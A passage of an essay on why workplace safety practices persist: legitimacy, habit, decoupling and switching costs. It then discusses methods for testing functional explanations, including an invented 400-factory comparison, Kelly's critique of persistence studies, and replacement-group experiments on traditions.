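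A rule does not explain why a practice persists if the practice continues unchanged after the rule has gone, or at sites where the rule never applied. Sometimes there is no rule. Rae says companies have often told him that they kept something because the regulator wanted it, when the regulator had told him that it did not. He thinks one inspector's request for a form can grow into a story that the company once lost a court case because it didn't have the form. The company then keeps the form because it believes it has to, so repealing rules would not end the practice, but a frank conversation with the regulator might.

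Rae also doubts that fear of fines can justify much of this work. A company that spends $100,000 to avoid a $50,000 fine loses money even if the fine was certain. But a contractor that fails a client's audit may lose work worth far more than any fine. Rae suspects that people who say they keep records for legal reasons often want a "social defence" against other people's criticism and their own fear of having done the wrong thing.

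### The cost of switching

Suppose a chemical plant spent $400,000 on software for issuing work permits. A newer system would prevent the same accidents and cost $30,000 a year less to run, but moving the records and retraining the staff would cost $250,000. The plant would need more than eight years to recover the cost of switching, so it may sensibly keep the old system. The original $400,000 should not affect the decision, because the plant cannot get it back. However, the managers who approved it may not want to admit that they chose badly.

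In *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, Pierson (2000) argues that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once started. The blog post *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) mentions several reasons for this, including money already committed, knowledge that is useful only for the original choice, and people with a stake in keeping it. Each new employee who learns the plant's old permit system makes that system a little more expensive to abandon.

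These costs explain why an organisation stays with a worse practice when a better one exists. They do less to explain why it keeps a useless one, since it could stop and save the effort. But stopping can also be hard if people demand proof first. Rae became interested in clutter when he heard a general manager for safety complain about Take 5 cards. The manager could have introduced the cards overnight with no evidence that they worked, but to remove them he needed the board's approval and evidence that they did not work. He also worried about what might happen afterwards.

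We can test whether switching costs are responsible by looking at what happens when they fall. If the software's supplier closes, the plant has to move its records and retrain its staff anyway. If the plant then pays extra to rebuild the old permit process in the new system, something other than switching costs kept the process going.

### The people who deliver the practice

Safety practices give some people jobs, fees and influence. A training company wants its courses to continue, and a safety department that runs an audit programme may lose staff if the programme ends. The people who benefit in these ways also tend to supply the evidence on whether the practice works. Rae thinks safety managers are strongly inclined to believe in their current activities, partly because workers find it safer to praise the activities than to complain to the manager who runs them.

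Rae and his colleague David Provan connect clutter with the growth of safety as a separate profession. Safety staff usually do not choose the equipment, hire the workers or design the work, so their main way to influence other people is to create procedures and paperwork. Rae calls this link tentative. Some of that paperwork may also be essential.

Other evidence is hard to explain by self-interest alone. The general manager who complained about the cards was in charge of safety. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk to an Australian workplace regulator's audience, Provan (2020) describes asking a company's safety team of about 150 people how much each of some 25 practices reduced risk. More than half of the practices got a neutral response. People defending their jobs would presumably have rated them higher, though they might defend a practice to outsiders and still be frank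 with a researcher. Critics of clutter can have interests too, and Provan founded a safety consultancy.

A clearer test is to remove the provider's stake. Suppose a hospital pays an outside firm to run its safety audits, and the firm lobbies managers to renew the contract each year. The firm then leaves the business, and the hospital's own staff take over the audits without extra pay or posts. If the firm's stake was sustaining the audits, they should weaken. If they continue as before, something else supports them.

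### Legitimacy with outside audiences

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations adopt the structures their society considers proper, and that doing so brings them support whether or not the structures improve the work. They give the example of a No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it. They make the same point about safety departments and programmes. When nobody can tell what such a department produces, accountants value it by what similar departments cost elsewhere.

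Meyer and Rowan argue that legitimacy matters most where outsiders cannot easily judge results. Customers can inspect a car, but can less easily tell whether a school has educated its pupils. Protection against rare accidents is also hard to judge, because even the organisation may need decades of data to measure it. Meyer and Rowan present no data of their own, but they suggest comparing similar organisations in places where people do and do not expect a given department, and testing whether banks lend more to companies that have the expected structures. A safety version could show clients two contractors that differ only in whether they have a safety department, and ask which they would hire.

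Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, apply this reasoning to safety. "Safety work" is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as audits and risk assessments. The "safety of work" is the prevention of injury. They argue that because the safety of work is very hard to demonstrate, organisations offer evidence of safety work instead, and that without that evidence they could not convince others to let them operate. According to *Smoke screen safety*, a blog post critical of the paper, Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds: affirming that safety matters, proving it to outsiders, setting rules, and changing the physical environment. A machine guard belongs to the last kind and can prevent an injury even if no outsider knows about it. Their paper proposes a model of why organisations do safety work but does not test how long each kind lasts.

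The sociologist Lee Clarke examined an extreme case in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a study of plans for large oil spills, evacuations around nuclear power stations and civil defence in a nuclear war. Planners had little or no experience of these disasters, so they borrowed from events that looked similar and wrote as if the comparison were valid. Clarke calls the results "fantasy documents" because they serve mainly to persuade people that organisations can control dangers they have no proven way to control. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989, equipment took more than twice as long to arrive as the roughly five hours stated in the oil companies' plan. Clarke worked from documents and case histories, and he chose cases with plans that were hard to believe, so his book does not show what share of disaster plans are fantasies. He accepts that plans can be realistic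 when organisations have experience to base them on.

If legitimacy sustains a practice, people should take less care over it when no outsider can see it. If auditors visit a site only by day and nobody keeps the hazard cards, but the night shift fills them in as carefully as the day shift, that would be evidence against this explanation.

### Habit

People can also keep performing a practice because it is what they do, without thinking it useful, required or admired. Provan describes a company whose drivers had to submit a form with their route and planned breaks before each journey. A couple of years later, the company fitted its vehicles with live tracking, which an operations centre monitored around the clock, but drivers kept submitting the form. When Provan asked why, the company first said it needed to know where people were, then conceded that it probably no longer needed the form.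 A participant in the study by Raheemy and colleagues described induction training on work the site no longer did, which stayed because it had "always been there".

One person's habit may end when that person leaves. A practice lasts longer once it has been institutionalised, meaning that people have come to treat it as a fact or rule that does not depend on particular people. New drivers would then fill in the journey form because that is how the company does journeys. Lynne Zucker's laboratory experiments tested whether newcomers keep up a practice for this kind of reason. Gouldner's survivals, which give nothing back to the people who sustain them, would often last in this way.

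A practice kept only out of habit should not survive much scrutiny. The journey form fits that description, since the company could not defend its reasons for the form beyond a question or two. Habit is a poor explanation for the activities that companies kept after taking part in trials, because the managers had examined those activities closely and had seen the results. The wish for a defence against blame fits those cases better. In a discussion of the Take 5 study on a forum run by the New Zealand magazine Safeguard, a participant cited Havinga's suggestion that reducing workers' need to defend themselves would help. If that need sustains the cards, replacing them with a better planning tool would not be enough, because workers would still want something to show after an accident.

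### Decoupling

Decoupling means keeping a practice's formal appearance while the work or decisions it should govern go on without it. According to Meyer and Rowan, this can be stable because general rules often fit particular situations badly, but an organisation that abandoned them would lose support. So it keeps the rules on paper, lets its staff do what the situation requires, and avoids inspections that would expose the gap. Accreditors and boards often cooperate by taking the paperwork at face value. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud, since people who trust one another may work hard informally to make things go well.

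Provan saw informal safety work of this kind when builders were digging his swimming pool. When they hit a large rock, they stopped, talked it over, and planned the job before going on, all without paperwork. Yet when they learned his profession, they told him he would see no safety there. A trade article in Water Source, *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering*, reports something similar from an Australian water company's renewal programme. Researchers from Griffith University found that safety documents had little to do with keeping workers safe, and that the teams managed safety through their own ways of working. The work was routine and highly repetitive, so documents might matter more where crews face unfamiliar hazards.

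Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling in 2012. In the first, an organisation has a policy but people do not carry it out. In the second, people carry it out faithfully, but it does little to achieve its stated purpose. Provan describes workers who fill in a week's hazard cards on a Sunday afternoon over a couple of beers, leaving only the date and time blank. This is the first form, because they complete the cards without assessing the hazards. A crew would show the second form if it discussed every item on the card each morning and then worked exactly as it would have done anyway.

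These need different evidence and different remedies. An observer can find out whether an assessment took place by watching the crew. The observer can find out whether it changed anything only by comparing the work with and without it, or by following what happens to a hazard after someone writes it down. Stricter enforcement might help with the Sunday cards, but if the crew already holds a discussion that changes nothing, enforcement would only make them spend more time on it.

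Completed forms may not show which problem an organisation has. At a mining site, Provan and the company went through about 8,000 hazard cards from one month and found two that identified a hazard. It is hard to believe that the mine had no other hazards that month, so the rest may have come from workers who ticked the boxes without looking, or who looked but did not write anything down. The same worker had filled in both cards that identified a hazard, on consecutive days, because a machine was broken. He put off the job both times, but on the third day he did it even though the machine was still broken. His assessments were genuine, but nobody had acted on them. Similarly, an AI developer could run every evaluation and release its model whatever the results.

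Audits can encourage both forms. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) describes how auditing in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and other public services. Auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for controlling it, and organisations learned to make themselves easy to audit. Power thinks this can go wrong if a special office satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before, or if the audit "colonises" the work, so that people change what they do to suit the auditors' measures. His book interprets developments in many fields but does not measure how often either happens.

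Rae reports signs of the first outcome in safety manuals. His team checked who had opened the electronic files and found mainly safety staff preparing for audits. A complaint in the study by Raheemy and colleagues looks more like the second. One participant received about a dozen near-miss reports a week, too many to read, and thought that workers kept submitting them because management wanted the numbers. Such activity can do harm if managers rely on it. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide unwarranted assurance.

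### Is legitimacy a benefit?

A defender of functional explanation could object that legitimacy is itself a benefit. Suppose a construction company keeps its hazard cards because clients hire only contractors that use them. The cards reassure clients, and the company benefits by winning contracts. Its managers notice this and keep the cards, which they would otherwise have dropped. All five premises of the functional argument are true, so legitimacy seems to be a functional explanation rather than a rival to one.

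The objection holds for the company. The cards' proper function is to win contracts, since that is the effect for which the company has kept them. Rae and Provan argue similarly that safety work may be necessary even where it prevents no injuries. The workers may also benefit, since they would lose their jobs if the company lost its clients.

If only the clients' approval matters, the workers' safety does not help to explain why the company keeps the card. Imagine two versions of the card that look equally good to clients, one of which halves injuries while the other does nothing. The company would have no reason to prefer the first, and the second would last just as long. This would change if the clients compared injury rates and hired the safer contractor, because the company would then lose work if its card stopped preventing injuries. For any audience, we therefore need to ask whether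 it responds to the protection or only to the appearance of it.

The same objection applies to most of the other rival explanations. A company that obeys a rule benefits by avoiding penalties, a trainer benefits from fees, and a plant that keeps its old software saves the cost of replacing it. If a benefit to anyone were enough, nearly every practice that somebody has a reason to keep would have a functional explanation, and we would learn very little from the claim that a practice lasts because of its benefits. A functional claim therefore has to include who benefits. "The cards persist because they win contracts for the company" and "the cards persist because they prevent injuries to workers" are different claims, and the first can be true when the second is false.

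### Predictions

The table shows what each explanation predicts when one thing changes. Each row assumes that nothing else supports the practice. This is rarely true, so in most cases we should expect a practice to weaken rather than vanish.

If the practice stops protecting people but continues as before, that is evidence against the first explanation, but it doesn't settle which of the others is correct. To find out, we need to see how the practice responds to some other change, such as when a rule is repealed or a client leaves. Switching costs and habit are the hardest to separate, because either would keep the practice going through most changes. Offering the organisation a cheap and easy replacement would help, since it removes the cost of switching but leaves the habit in place.

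| What keeps the practice going | The benefit to the people protected stops | The mandate is lifted | The outside audience leaves | The staff are replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the people protected | Weakens once somebody notices | Continues | Continues, unless the audience was the one responding to the benefit | Continues if the new staff respond to results |
| Legal or contractual compulsion | Continues | Weakens, unless people still believe in the duty | Continues while someone enforces the duty | Continues |
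| Cost of switching | Continues | Continues | Continues | Weakens if the new staff need training in any case |
| Interests of the staff or firms that deliver it | Continues | Continues while their posts or contracts do | Continues unless the audience was paying | Continues if the new staff have the same stake; weakens if they do not |
| Legitimacy with outsiders | Continues unless the audience finds out and cares | Continues if the audience still expects it | Weakens | Continues |
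| Habit | Continues | Continues | Continues | Weakens, unless newcomers learn it as the normal way to work |

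## How to test whether benefits keep a practice going

To explain a practice functionally is to claim that it has a certain effect and that it persists because of that effect. Researchers can test both claims. Kincaid (1990), in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, considered much functionalism bad science but thought the problem was "not one of principle but of practice."

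His test of whether a practice persists because of its effect comes from biology, according to AcaWiki's summary of the paper. Biologists correlate traits with environments, such as thick fur with cold climates. Researchers could similarly check whether medication reviews are common in hospitals that give many dangerous drugs and rare in hospitals that give few. The reasoning is that a review would be the best solution for hospitals that give many dangerous drugs, that some selection process makes the best solutions prevail, and that these hospitals do have reviews.

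The assumption about selection needs separate evidence. When the harm is rare, selection between organisations can take more than a century, so many hospitals may not have the practices that would suit them best. A regulator could also produce the correlation by requiring reviews wherever staff give dangerous drugs, even if the reviews prevent no harm. Kincaid proposes controlling for other possible causes, for example by comparing only hospitals that the rule does not cover.

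### When the cause is itself a causal relation

"The review persists because it reduces errors" is what philosophers call a second-order causal claim, because the cause is itself a causal relation (the review's effect on errors) rather than just the review meeting. Steel (2005) argues in *Mechanisms and Functional Hypotheses in Social Science* that such claims create a special difficulty for testing functional explanations, and disagrees with philosophers who think we can test them like any other causal claim.

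Suppose hospital directors renew a safety review whenever errors stay below 30 a month. At some hospitals the review brought errors below 30, while at others barcode scanners did and the review had no effect. The directors renew the review at both kinds of hospital, so a researcher would find that reviews persist where errors are low. But the review's effect on errors helps keep it going only at the hospitals where it reduced them.

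The researcher therefore needs to know how much difference the review makes at each hospital. This requires a comparison within each one, perhaps between wards that act on the review's findings and wards that do not. Even a strong correlation between the review's benefits and its persistence would not show that the benefits keep it going, because a third factor could produce both, as with the honest staff who made reviews useful and also enjoyed attending them.

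Steel thinks that evidence about mechanisms can resolve the difficulty. In this example, the researcher could find out which figures the directors see. A director who sees only the hospital's monthly total would renew the review even if the scanners had caused the drop in errors. A director who sees separate figures for wards with and without the review could respond to the review's own contribution. Steel adds that the mechanism need not consist of interactions between individuals. It could include an insurer's payment formula or the closure of hospitals with poor results.

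Like Cohen, Kincaid (2021), in *Mechanisms, good and bad*, argues that we can sometimes establish a cause without knowing the steps between it and its effect. If every causal claim required knowledge of intermediate steps, the claims about those steps would require knowledge of further steps, without end. Evidence about intermediate steps also relies partly on correlations, so it cannot replace correlational evidence. Kincaid concludes that the value of evidence about intermediate steps depends on what we already know and which alternative explanations remain.

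Evidence about how a safety practice's benefits relate to its survival is often valuable, because rival explanations can agree that a review prevents errors and has lasted, and differ only about what connects the two. An experiment that randomly varied how well the review prevents errors could show that this effect matters to the review's survival without showing who responds to it, but hospitals will rarely agree to stop a useful review from working.

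### Taking away the benefit or the support

In *Persistence*, a survey of research that traces modern conditions to the distant past, Voth (2020) argues that to understand why something persists, we need to study what makes it go away. The most direct way to do this for a safety practice is to remove its benefit while leaving people able to continue it.

Researchers can study what happens when a practice loses its benefit without putting anyone in danger. Suppose nurses check every day that a concentrated drug on their ward carries the right warning label, and the pharmacy then begins to supply the drug already diluted. The check no longer prevents anything, but the nurses, their timetable and the accreditor are the same as before. If the benefit was sustaining the check, nurses should do it less often once somebody notices that it has become pointless.

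If the nurses stop doing the check, the researcher should see whether the ward's other daily checks have stopped too. If they have, a staff shortage is a better explanation. If the nurses continue, either something else supports the check or nobody has noticed the change. Asking the nurses may settle which. But if a practice is meant to prevent a once-in-a-century accident, people may be unable to notice such a change, so we learn very little when the practice continues.

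A researcher can also look for cases where support that depends on following a practice ends, but the practice is still beneficial. Suppose an insurer gives factories a $20,000 discount for testing their sprinklers every month, then leaves the region. If many factories stop testing even though the tests still find faulty sprinklers, the discount probably helped to sustain the tests.

That would satisfy only part of Gouldner's account. The insurer may have given the $20,000 discount to any factory that submitted a signed form, even if its tests were useless. To connect the discount to safety, the researcher would have to show that the insurer had reduced it, or would have reduced it, for factories whose tests stopped finding faults. If the factories keep testing after the insurer leaves, another source of support, such as a fire inspector or a large customer, may have replaced the discount.

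### Lifting a rule and replacing the staff

When one state repeals a safety rule and a similar state keeps it, researchers can compare how the practice changes in each. Suppose the share of factories that inspect their machines falls from 90% to 60% in the state that repeals the rule, and from 92% to 87% in the state that keeps it. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the repeal accounts for 25 points of the 30-point fall.

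The 60% of factories that still inspect their machines might do so because inspections work, because they always have, or because they think the rule still applies. Knowing which factories stopped would help distinguish these explanations. If they were mostly those whose inspections had found few faults, the benefit of inspecting probably affected the decision once the rule no longer applied.

But legislators may repeal a rule because factories already ignore it, in which case inspections would have declined anyway. Voth describes a similar problem in research on Germany. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that people who had lived under communism were more likely to favour redistribution, and attributed this to communist rule. Their explanation assumes that east and west were alike before 1945, but Becker, Mergele and Woessmann later showed that the east already had lower church attendance,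 more women in work and more support for the Communists. A study of a repealed rule therefore needs several years of records from before the repeal.

Replacing the staff can reveal whether a practice depends on particular people's habits. An extreme case is Kaliningrad, the formerly German city of Königsberg, where Soviet settlers replaced nearly the whole population after 1945. Fritsch and colleagues found broadly similar patterns of self-employment within industries in 1925 and 2010. They suggested that the newcomers had become aware of the region's scope for small business and passed this on. Voth thinks factories and infrastructure more likely explain the similarity, since the Soviets repaired much of what the Germans had left. When the regressions included the industrial structure of 1925, self-employment rates from that year no longer significantly predicted those of 2010.

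A checklist may outlast the nurses who used it because the hospital's software requires it before opening the next page. To find out whether a practice depends on the people or the place, researchers can follow people who move. Nunn and Wantchekon did this in their work on the African slave trade, as Voth explains. Africans whose families came from heavily raided areas were less trusting even after moving elsewhere, so local poverty could not explain all of their distrust. Similarly, a nurse who keeps doing a check at a new hospital that does not require it probably does it from habit or conviction. If she stops on arrival, something at her old hospital probably kept her doing it.

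### How soon organisations drop a practice

Time-to-abandonment analysis compares how soon different organisations drop a practice. For each period, it estimates the chance that an organisation still using the practice will drop it. If 100 hospitals start a review and 20 drop it within a year, the first year's rate is 20%. If 8 of the remaining 80 drop it in the second year, that year's rate is 10%.

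This method includes organisations that have not dropped the practice by the end of the study. If a hospital started its review three years ago and still holds it, the review has lasted at least three years. Leaving such hospitals out would make reviews look shorter-lived than they are. Researchers can compare how quickly hospitals drop reviews that work and reviews that do not, provided they measured the benefit before any hospital dropped its review.

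A falling rate of abandonment doesn't by itself show that people come to take reviews for granted, because the rate also falls when the hospitals most likely to drop the review tend to do so first. Suppose 50 of the 100 hospitals have a 40% chance of dropping the review each year and the other 50 never drop it. We would expect 20 hospitals to drop it in the first year, 12 of the remaining 80 in the second, and about 7 of the remaining 68 in the third. The overall rate falls from 20% to 15% to about 11%, although each hospital's chance of dropping the review stays the same.

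The researcher also has to decide what counts as dropping a practice. A hospital that replaces its review with better software has kept the benefit, and one that closes has not decided anything about the review, so these cases need separate categories. A practice may also lapse and return between two visits. Voth gives an example from Austria, where Ochsner and Roesel studied towns that had suffered in the Ottoman invasions of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. These towns were no more right-wing than others in the twentieth century, but became so after a far-right party began to campaign against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005. Someone who looked only at the invasions and recent votes would wrongly conclude that the difference had lasted for centuries. A hospital that held reviews in 2005 and 2025 could likewise have gone without them for 15 years in between.

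Even a careful time-to-abandonment analysis shows only which practices end sooner. If useless reviews end sooner, the researcher still has to find out whether anyone ended them because they were useless.

### Following a decision

Budgets, minutes and emails can show how an organisation decided to keep or cut a practice. The most useful decisions to study are those in which managers had a real choice. Mitchell argues in *"Why" Functions* that something's consequences can explain why it is there if they led to its selection from several options. If a hospital had money for only two of its five safety meetings and kept the two that had prevented the most errors, that benefit probably affected its choice.

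The order of events can rule out some explanations. If the finance office approved the review in March and the error figures first arrived in May, those figures cannot explain the approval. A researcher can also ask whether the manager opened the figures, whether anyone proposed ending the review, and what happened to other meetings with poor results.

The reasons managers give for keeping a practice are less reliable evidence of why it persists. Managers who expect a lawyer or inspector to read the minutes of a meeting will probably write that they kept a safety review for patient safety, whatever their motive. If a practice continues out of habit, there may be no minutes, because nobody discusses it. A detailed account of one hospital's decision also does not show how other hospitals decide.

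Researchers could test managers' response to results more directly by controlling who sees them. Suppose 60 hospitals agree to measure what their reviews achieve. Researchers give the results to 30 randomly chosen directors before the annual budget meeting and to the other 30 afterwards. If, among hospitals with equally poor results, directors who have seen the results cut reviews more often than those who have not, the results are affecting decisions. This would not show that directors look for such results when no researcher provides them.

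### Good managers and missing failures

The main confound in these comparisons is good management. A well-run hospital may get more out of its review because staff act on the findings. It may also keep all its meetings going because somebody organises them properly. Effective reviews would then last longer even if nobody considered their effectiveness when deciding whether to continue them.

One remedy is to compare practices within the same hospital. If managers keep a review that works and drop an inspection that does not, their general competence at running meetings cannot explain the difference. The two practices should be similar in cost and legal status, since otherwise managers might drop one because it is more expensive.

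Statistical controls can help too, but some remove the effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose good results make a director enthusiastic about the review, and that enthusiasm keeps it going. A researcher who compares only equally enthusiastic directors removes this effect of results on persistence and may wrongly conclude that results do not matter. It is safer to control for measures of management taken before the review began.

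Persistence can also produce the benefit. A team that has met for ten years may catch more errors than a new one because it has had more practice. Long-running reviews would then look more effective than new ones, even though they became more effective only after years of practice. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the benefit early and then tracking which hospitals keep the reviews.

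Another common problem is studying only practices that lasted. If 80% of reviews that have run for 20 years prevent errors, that is little evidence of why they lasted, since 80% of the reviews that hospitals abandoned may also have prevented errors. Researchers need a list of every organisation that started the practice, including those that dropped it after a few months. Such lists are hard to assemble afterwards, because organisations seldom document practices they have abandoned.

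Published research can have a similar gap. Voth sees good reasons to expect that witch-hunting affected modern attitudes to women, but he knows of no paper that reports such a link. Researchers may have looked for one and found nothing. He also warns that trying many combinations of variables produces false positives. If a researcher correlates the persistence of 20 safety practices with five measures of benefit, about five of the 100 correlations will be significant at the usual 5% level even if no connection exists. Voth suggests that researchers register in advance which connections they expect and why.

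### An invented comparison of 400 sites

Suppose 400 factories start weekly machine inspections. In the first two years, researchers measure whether the inspections reduce injuries at each factory, then follow the factories for five more. At half of the factories, an insurer pays for the inspections and would stop paying if they no longer reduced claims. At the other half, head office provides a fixed safety budget whatever the results. Both halves contain equal numbers of effective and ineffective inspections. These figures are invented.

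| Support for the inspections | Do they reduce injuries? | Factories | Dropped within five years | Still inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contingent on the benefit | Yes | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Contingent on the benefit | No | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Not contingent | Yes | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Not contingent | No | 100 | 32 | 68 |

When cases are pooled regardless of who pays, factories dropped 20% of effective inspections and 36% of ineffective ones. Good management could also produce this difference, so it does not by itself establish a functional explanation.

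Where support was contingent, factories dropped ineffective inspections more often than effective ones, by 40 − 10 = 30 percentage points. Where it was not, the gap was 32 − 30 = 2 points. The two gaps differ by 28 points.

To judge whether chance could explain it, we need the standard error, which measures how much the 28 would typically vary if we repeated the study with similar factories. For four independent groups of 100, it is:

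√[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.32 × 0.68) / 100] ≈ 0.087

The difference is more than three times its standard error of about 9 points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 45 points. If the kind of support did not affect the gap, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 500 studies.

The result favours the explanation that inspections last because people support them for their benefit. If inspections lasted because of habit or a legal duty, there would be little reason to expect a gap in either half. Good management would produce a gap in both halves, unless it affected them differently.

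That exception matters because nobody assigned the funding at random. Managers who watch results closely may have chosen the insurer, and they might have dropped useless inspections whoever paid for them. The insurer may also send engineers who tell managers what the inspections achieve, and this information may cause the effect that the funding appears to have. If the insurer had drawn lots to decide which factories to fund, the managers' choice of funder could not explain the effect, but the engineers' information still could.

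The result also doesn't settle whose benefit keeps the inspections going, because the insurer responds to claims rather than injuries. Contingent support is far from the whole explanation, since 60 of the 100 ineffective inspections continued even where the insurer would stop paying for them.

Benefits may still matter where support is fixed. The 2-point gap has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be 10 points or more.

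In this example, a researcher who visited only the factories that still inspect their machines would see 288 factories, and inspections would work at 160 of them (56%). Without the original list, the researcher could not tell whether factories had dropped ineffective inspections or whether slightly more than half of inspections had been effective from the start.

### Kelly's warning from economic history

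The standard error of 9 assumes that each factory's decision is independent of the others. Economic historians have long argued about what happens when a similar assumption is false. Many have found that a modern feature of a place, such as its income or voting, correlates strongly with something that happened there centuries ago. They call this persistence, using the word more broadly than to mean that a practice continues.

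Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, argues that many of these correlations could be statistical artefacts. Neighbouring places tend to be alike. For example, neighbouring towns tend to have similar incomes, and they may also have had similar numbers of medieval heresy trials. Even if incomes and trials are unrelated, the regions with high incomes will often happen to be those that had many trials, or those that had few. A standard analysis treats every town as separate evidence of a connection, when a whole region may amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

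Kelly demonstrated this with random data. He scattered 200 imaginary sites over a square, generated two unrelated variables in which nearby sites had similar values, and tested for a connection. Researchers usually count a result as significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2. When there is no connection, about 5% of tests should give a significant result. Nearly half did when the similarity between sites faded out over three-tenths of the square's width.

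Kelly then replaced the historical variables in 27 published studies with this kind of random noise to see whether the noise did as well. Only about a quarter of the results were robust. In *Understanding Persistence*, he applied three checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies, and the estimated effects typically fell by more than half. He did not claim to have disproved any individual study.

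Voth, who co-wrote one of the studies Kelly criticised, replied that Kelly had chosen the weakest version of each result. Kelly had used the first regression in each paper, which usually leaves out the controls added later. One study, by Becker and Woessmann, linked Protestantism to education in nineteenth-century Prussia. In Kelly's test, noise outperformed the historical variable 56% of the time. When Voth added the study's own controls for location and district, that fell to 1%. He accepted that spatial correlation can cause errors but thought Kelly had greatly exaggerated them and that the standard corrections were good enough.

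Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper also called *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, answered the objection about controls by rerunning 30 studies with the full set of controls. Under the studies' original methods, random noise typically came out significant 27% of the time, rather than the expected 5% or so. Once they allowed for geographical trends and for similarity between neighbours, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level. The Prussian result was not one of them (p = 0.12).

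Conley and Kelly's method often divides the data into only four large regions. A t-statistic then has to exceed 3.2 instead of about 2, so many real effects would fail the test. They acknowledge that an insignificant result does not show that there is no effect. History may matter as much as the original studies claimed, but we cannot establish that from these data. Voth and Sascha Becker, who co-wrote the Prussian study, have since helped to write software for the problem. *Testing and Correcting for Spatial Unit Roots in Regression Analysis* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2026) presents tests and corrections for an extreme form of spatial correlation that can produce spurious results.

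Neighbouring hospitals may have similar safety practices because they share a regulator and hire from the same nursing school. Two factories at opposite ends of a country may also behave alike because they have the same owner. *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation* (2025) points out that correlation between places need not depend on distance alone, and that many standard adjustments for this correlation are badly biased.

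When the dependence between sites is weak, ignoring it mainly makes an estimate look more precise than it is. *Bandwidth Selection for Spatial HAC Standard Errors* (2026) explains that the estimate still approaches the true value as the sample grows. So in the invented study, the estimate of 28 points might be fair but its standard error of 9 too small.

Suppose the 400 factories belong to 40 companies with ten factories each, all of a company's factories fall in the same group, and decisions within a company have a correlation of 0.3. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 1.9, which raises it from 9 points to about 17. The confidence interval then runs from about −5 to 61 points, so the 28-point difference could be due to chance. Adding more factories from the same 40 companies would help little. The researcher would do better to recruit more companies,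 or find companies that have both kinds of funding and compare factories within each one.

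## Laboratory experiments on traditions in groups whose members change

Following 400 factories for seven years would be slow and expensive, but in a laboratory, psychologists can see within an afternoon whether a tradition continues after its founders leave. In the replacement method, a small group starts with some way of doing or judging something, and the experimenter replaces one member at a time with a newcomer. Each period between replacements counts as a generation. The experimenter records how long the tradition lasts after the last founder has left.

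Some of the later experiments use transmission chains instead. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (2019) explains that in a typical chain each person learns from one predecessor and cannot influence that predecessor. In a replacement group, newcomers usually learn from several people at once and can change what those people do.

### An exaggeration that wore off

Jacobs and Campbell (1961) pioneered the method using the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a motionless point of light in a dark room seems to move. Left to themselves, people judged that the light moved about 4 inches. The experimental groups had two to four members, of whom one to three were plants who claimed to see the light move 15 or 16 inches.

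The naive members went along with the plants at first. *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving* (Baum, Richerson and colleagues, 2004) reports that the exaggeration continued for several generations after the last plant left, gradually shrinking to normal. Jacobs and Campbell thought it shrank partly because each newcomer gave slightly lower figures than the people already in the room. The number of plants made little clear difference, although Jacobs and Campbell had expected the groups with the most plants to keep the tradition indefinitely.

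They concluded from this that every lasting cultural belief, even a superstition, must have some inherent value. *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution* (Caldwell and Eve, 2014) reports their reasoning, which was that social influence alone could not hold out against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction".

An experiment with a point of light is limited evidence for that conclusion. The tradition faced unusually strong opposition because every newcomer's own impression contradicted it, whereas a new nurse has no such impression of how many items a surgical checklist should have.

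MacNeil and Sherif (1976), in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, also thought that Jacobs and Campbell had chosen an implausible tradition. Jacobs and Campbell's plants gave answers within an inch of each other, whereas people's judgements of the light normally spread over about 7 inches. MacNeil and Sherif therefore gave their plants a 7-inch range, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Each group had four male high school students, who made 30 judgements aloud in each generation. The plants left one by one over three generations, and the experiment continued for eight more.

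| Generation after the last plant left | Newcomer's judgements within the planted range of 9–15 inches | Newcomer's judgements within the planted range of 15–21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 55% |
| 2 | 82% | 23% |
| 4 | 70% | 5% |
| 6 | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 25% | 0% |

The less extreme tradition lasted much longer. Even the more extreme one may have had a lasting effect, since its groups still averaged 6.5 inches in the eighth generation, against 4.6 in groups that never had confederates. But there were only two groups of each kind, and by then the differences were no longer statistically significant.

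No answer benefited these groups more than any other, so the results don't test whether benefits keep a tradition going. They show that a tradition fades faster the further it is from what newcomers would do if left alone. MacNeil and Sherif give an example from the US Army, where enlisted men used to address officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Many new soldiers joined during the Second World War, and within a year only a few old-timers still spoke that way. But they admit that other arbitrary norms, such as English spelling, last for centuries. Anyone who uses a more sensible spelling risks looking ignorant, and nobody in the dark room faced a similar penalty.

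### Procedures that took more effort

Weick and Gilfillan (1971) studied procedures instead of judgements. Three people, who could not communicate, each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target. At least 25 procedures could achieve this. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced members over 11 generations. As MacNeil and Sherif describe the results, groups taught a complicated procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation. The easy procedures lasted to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

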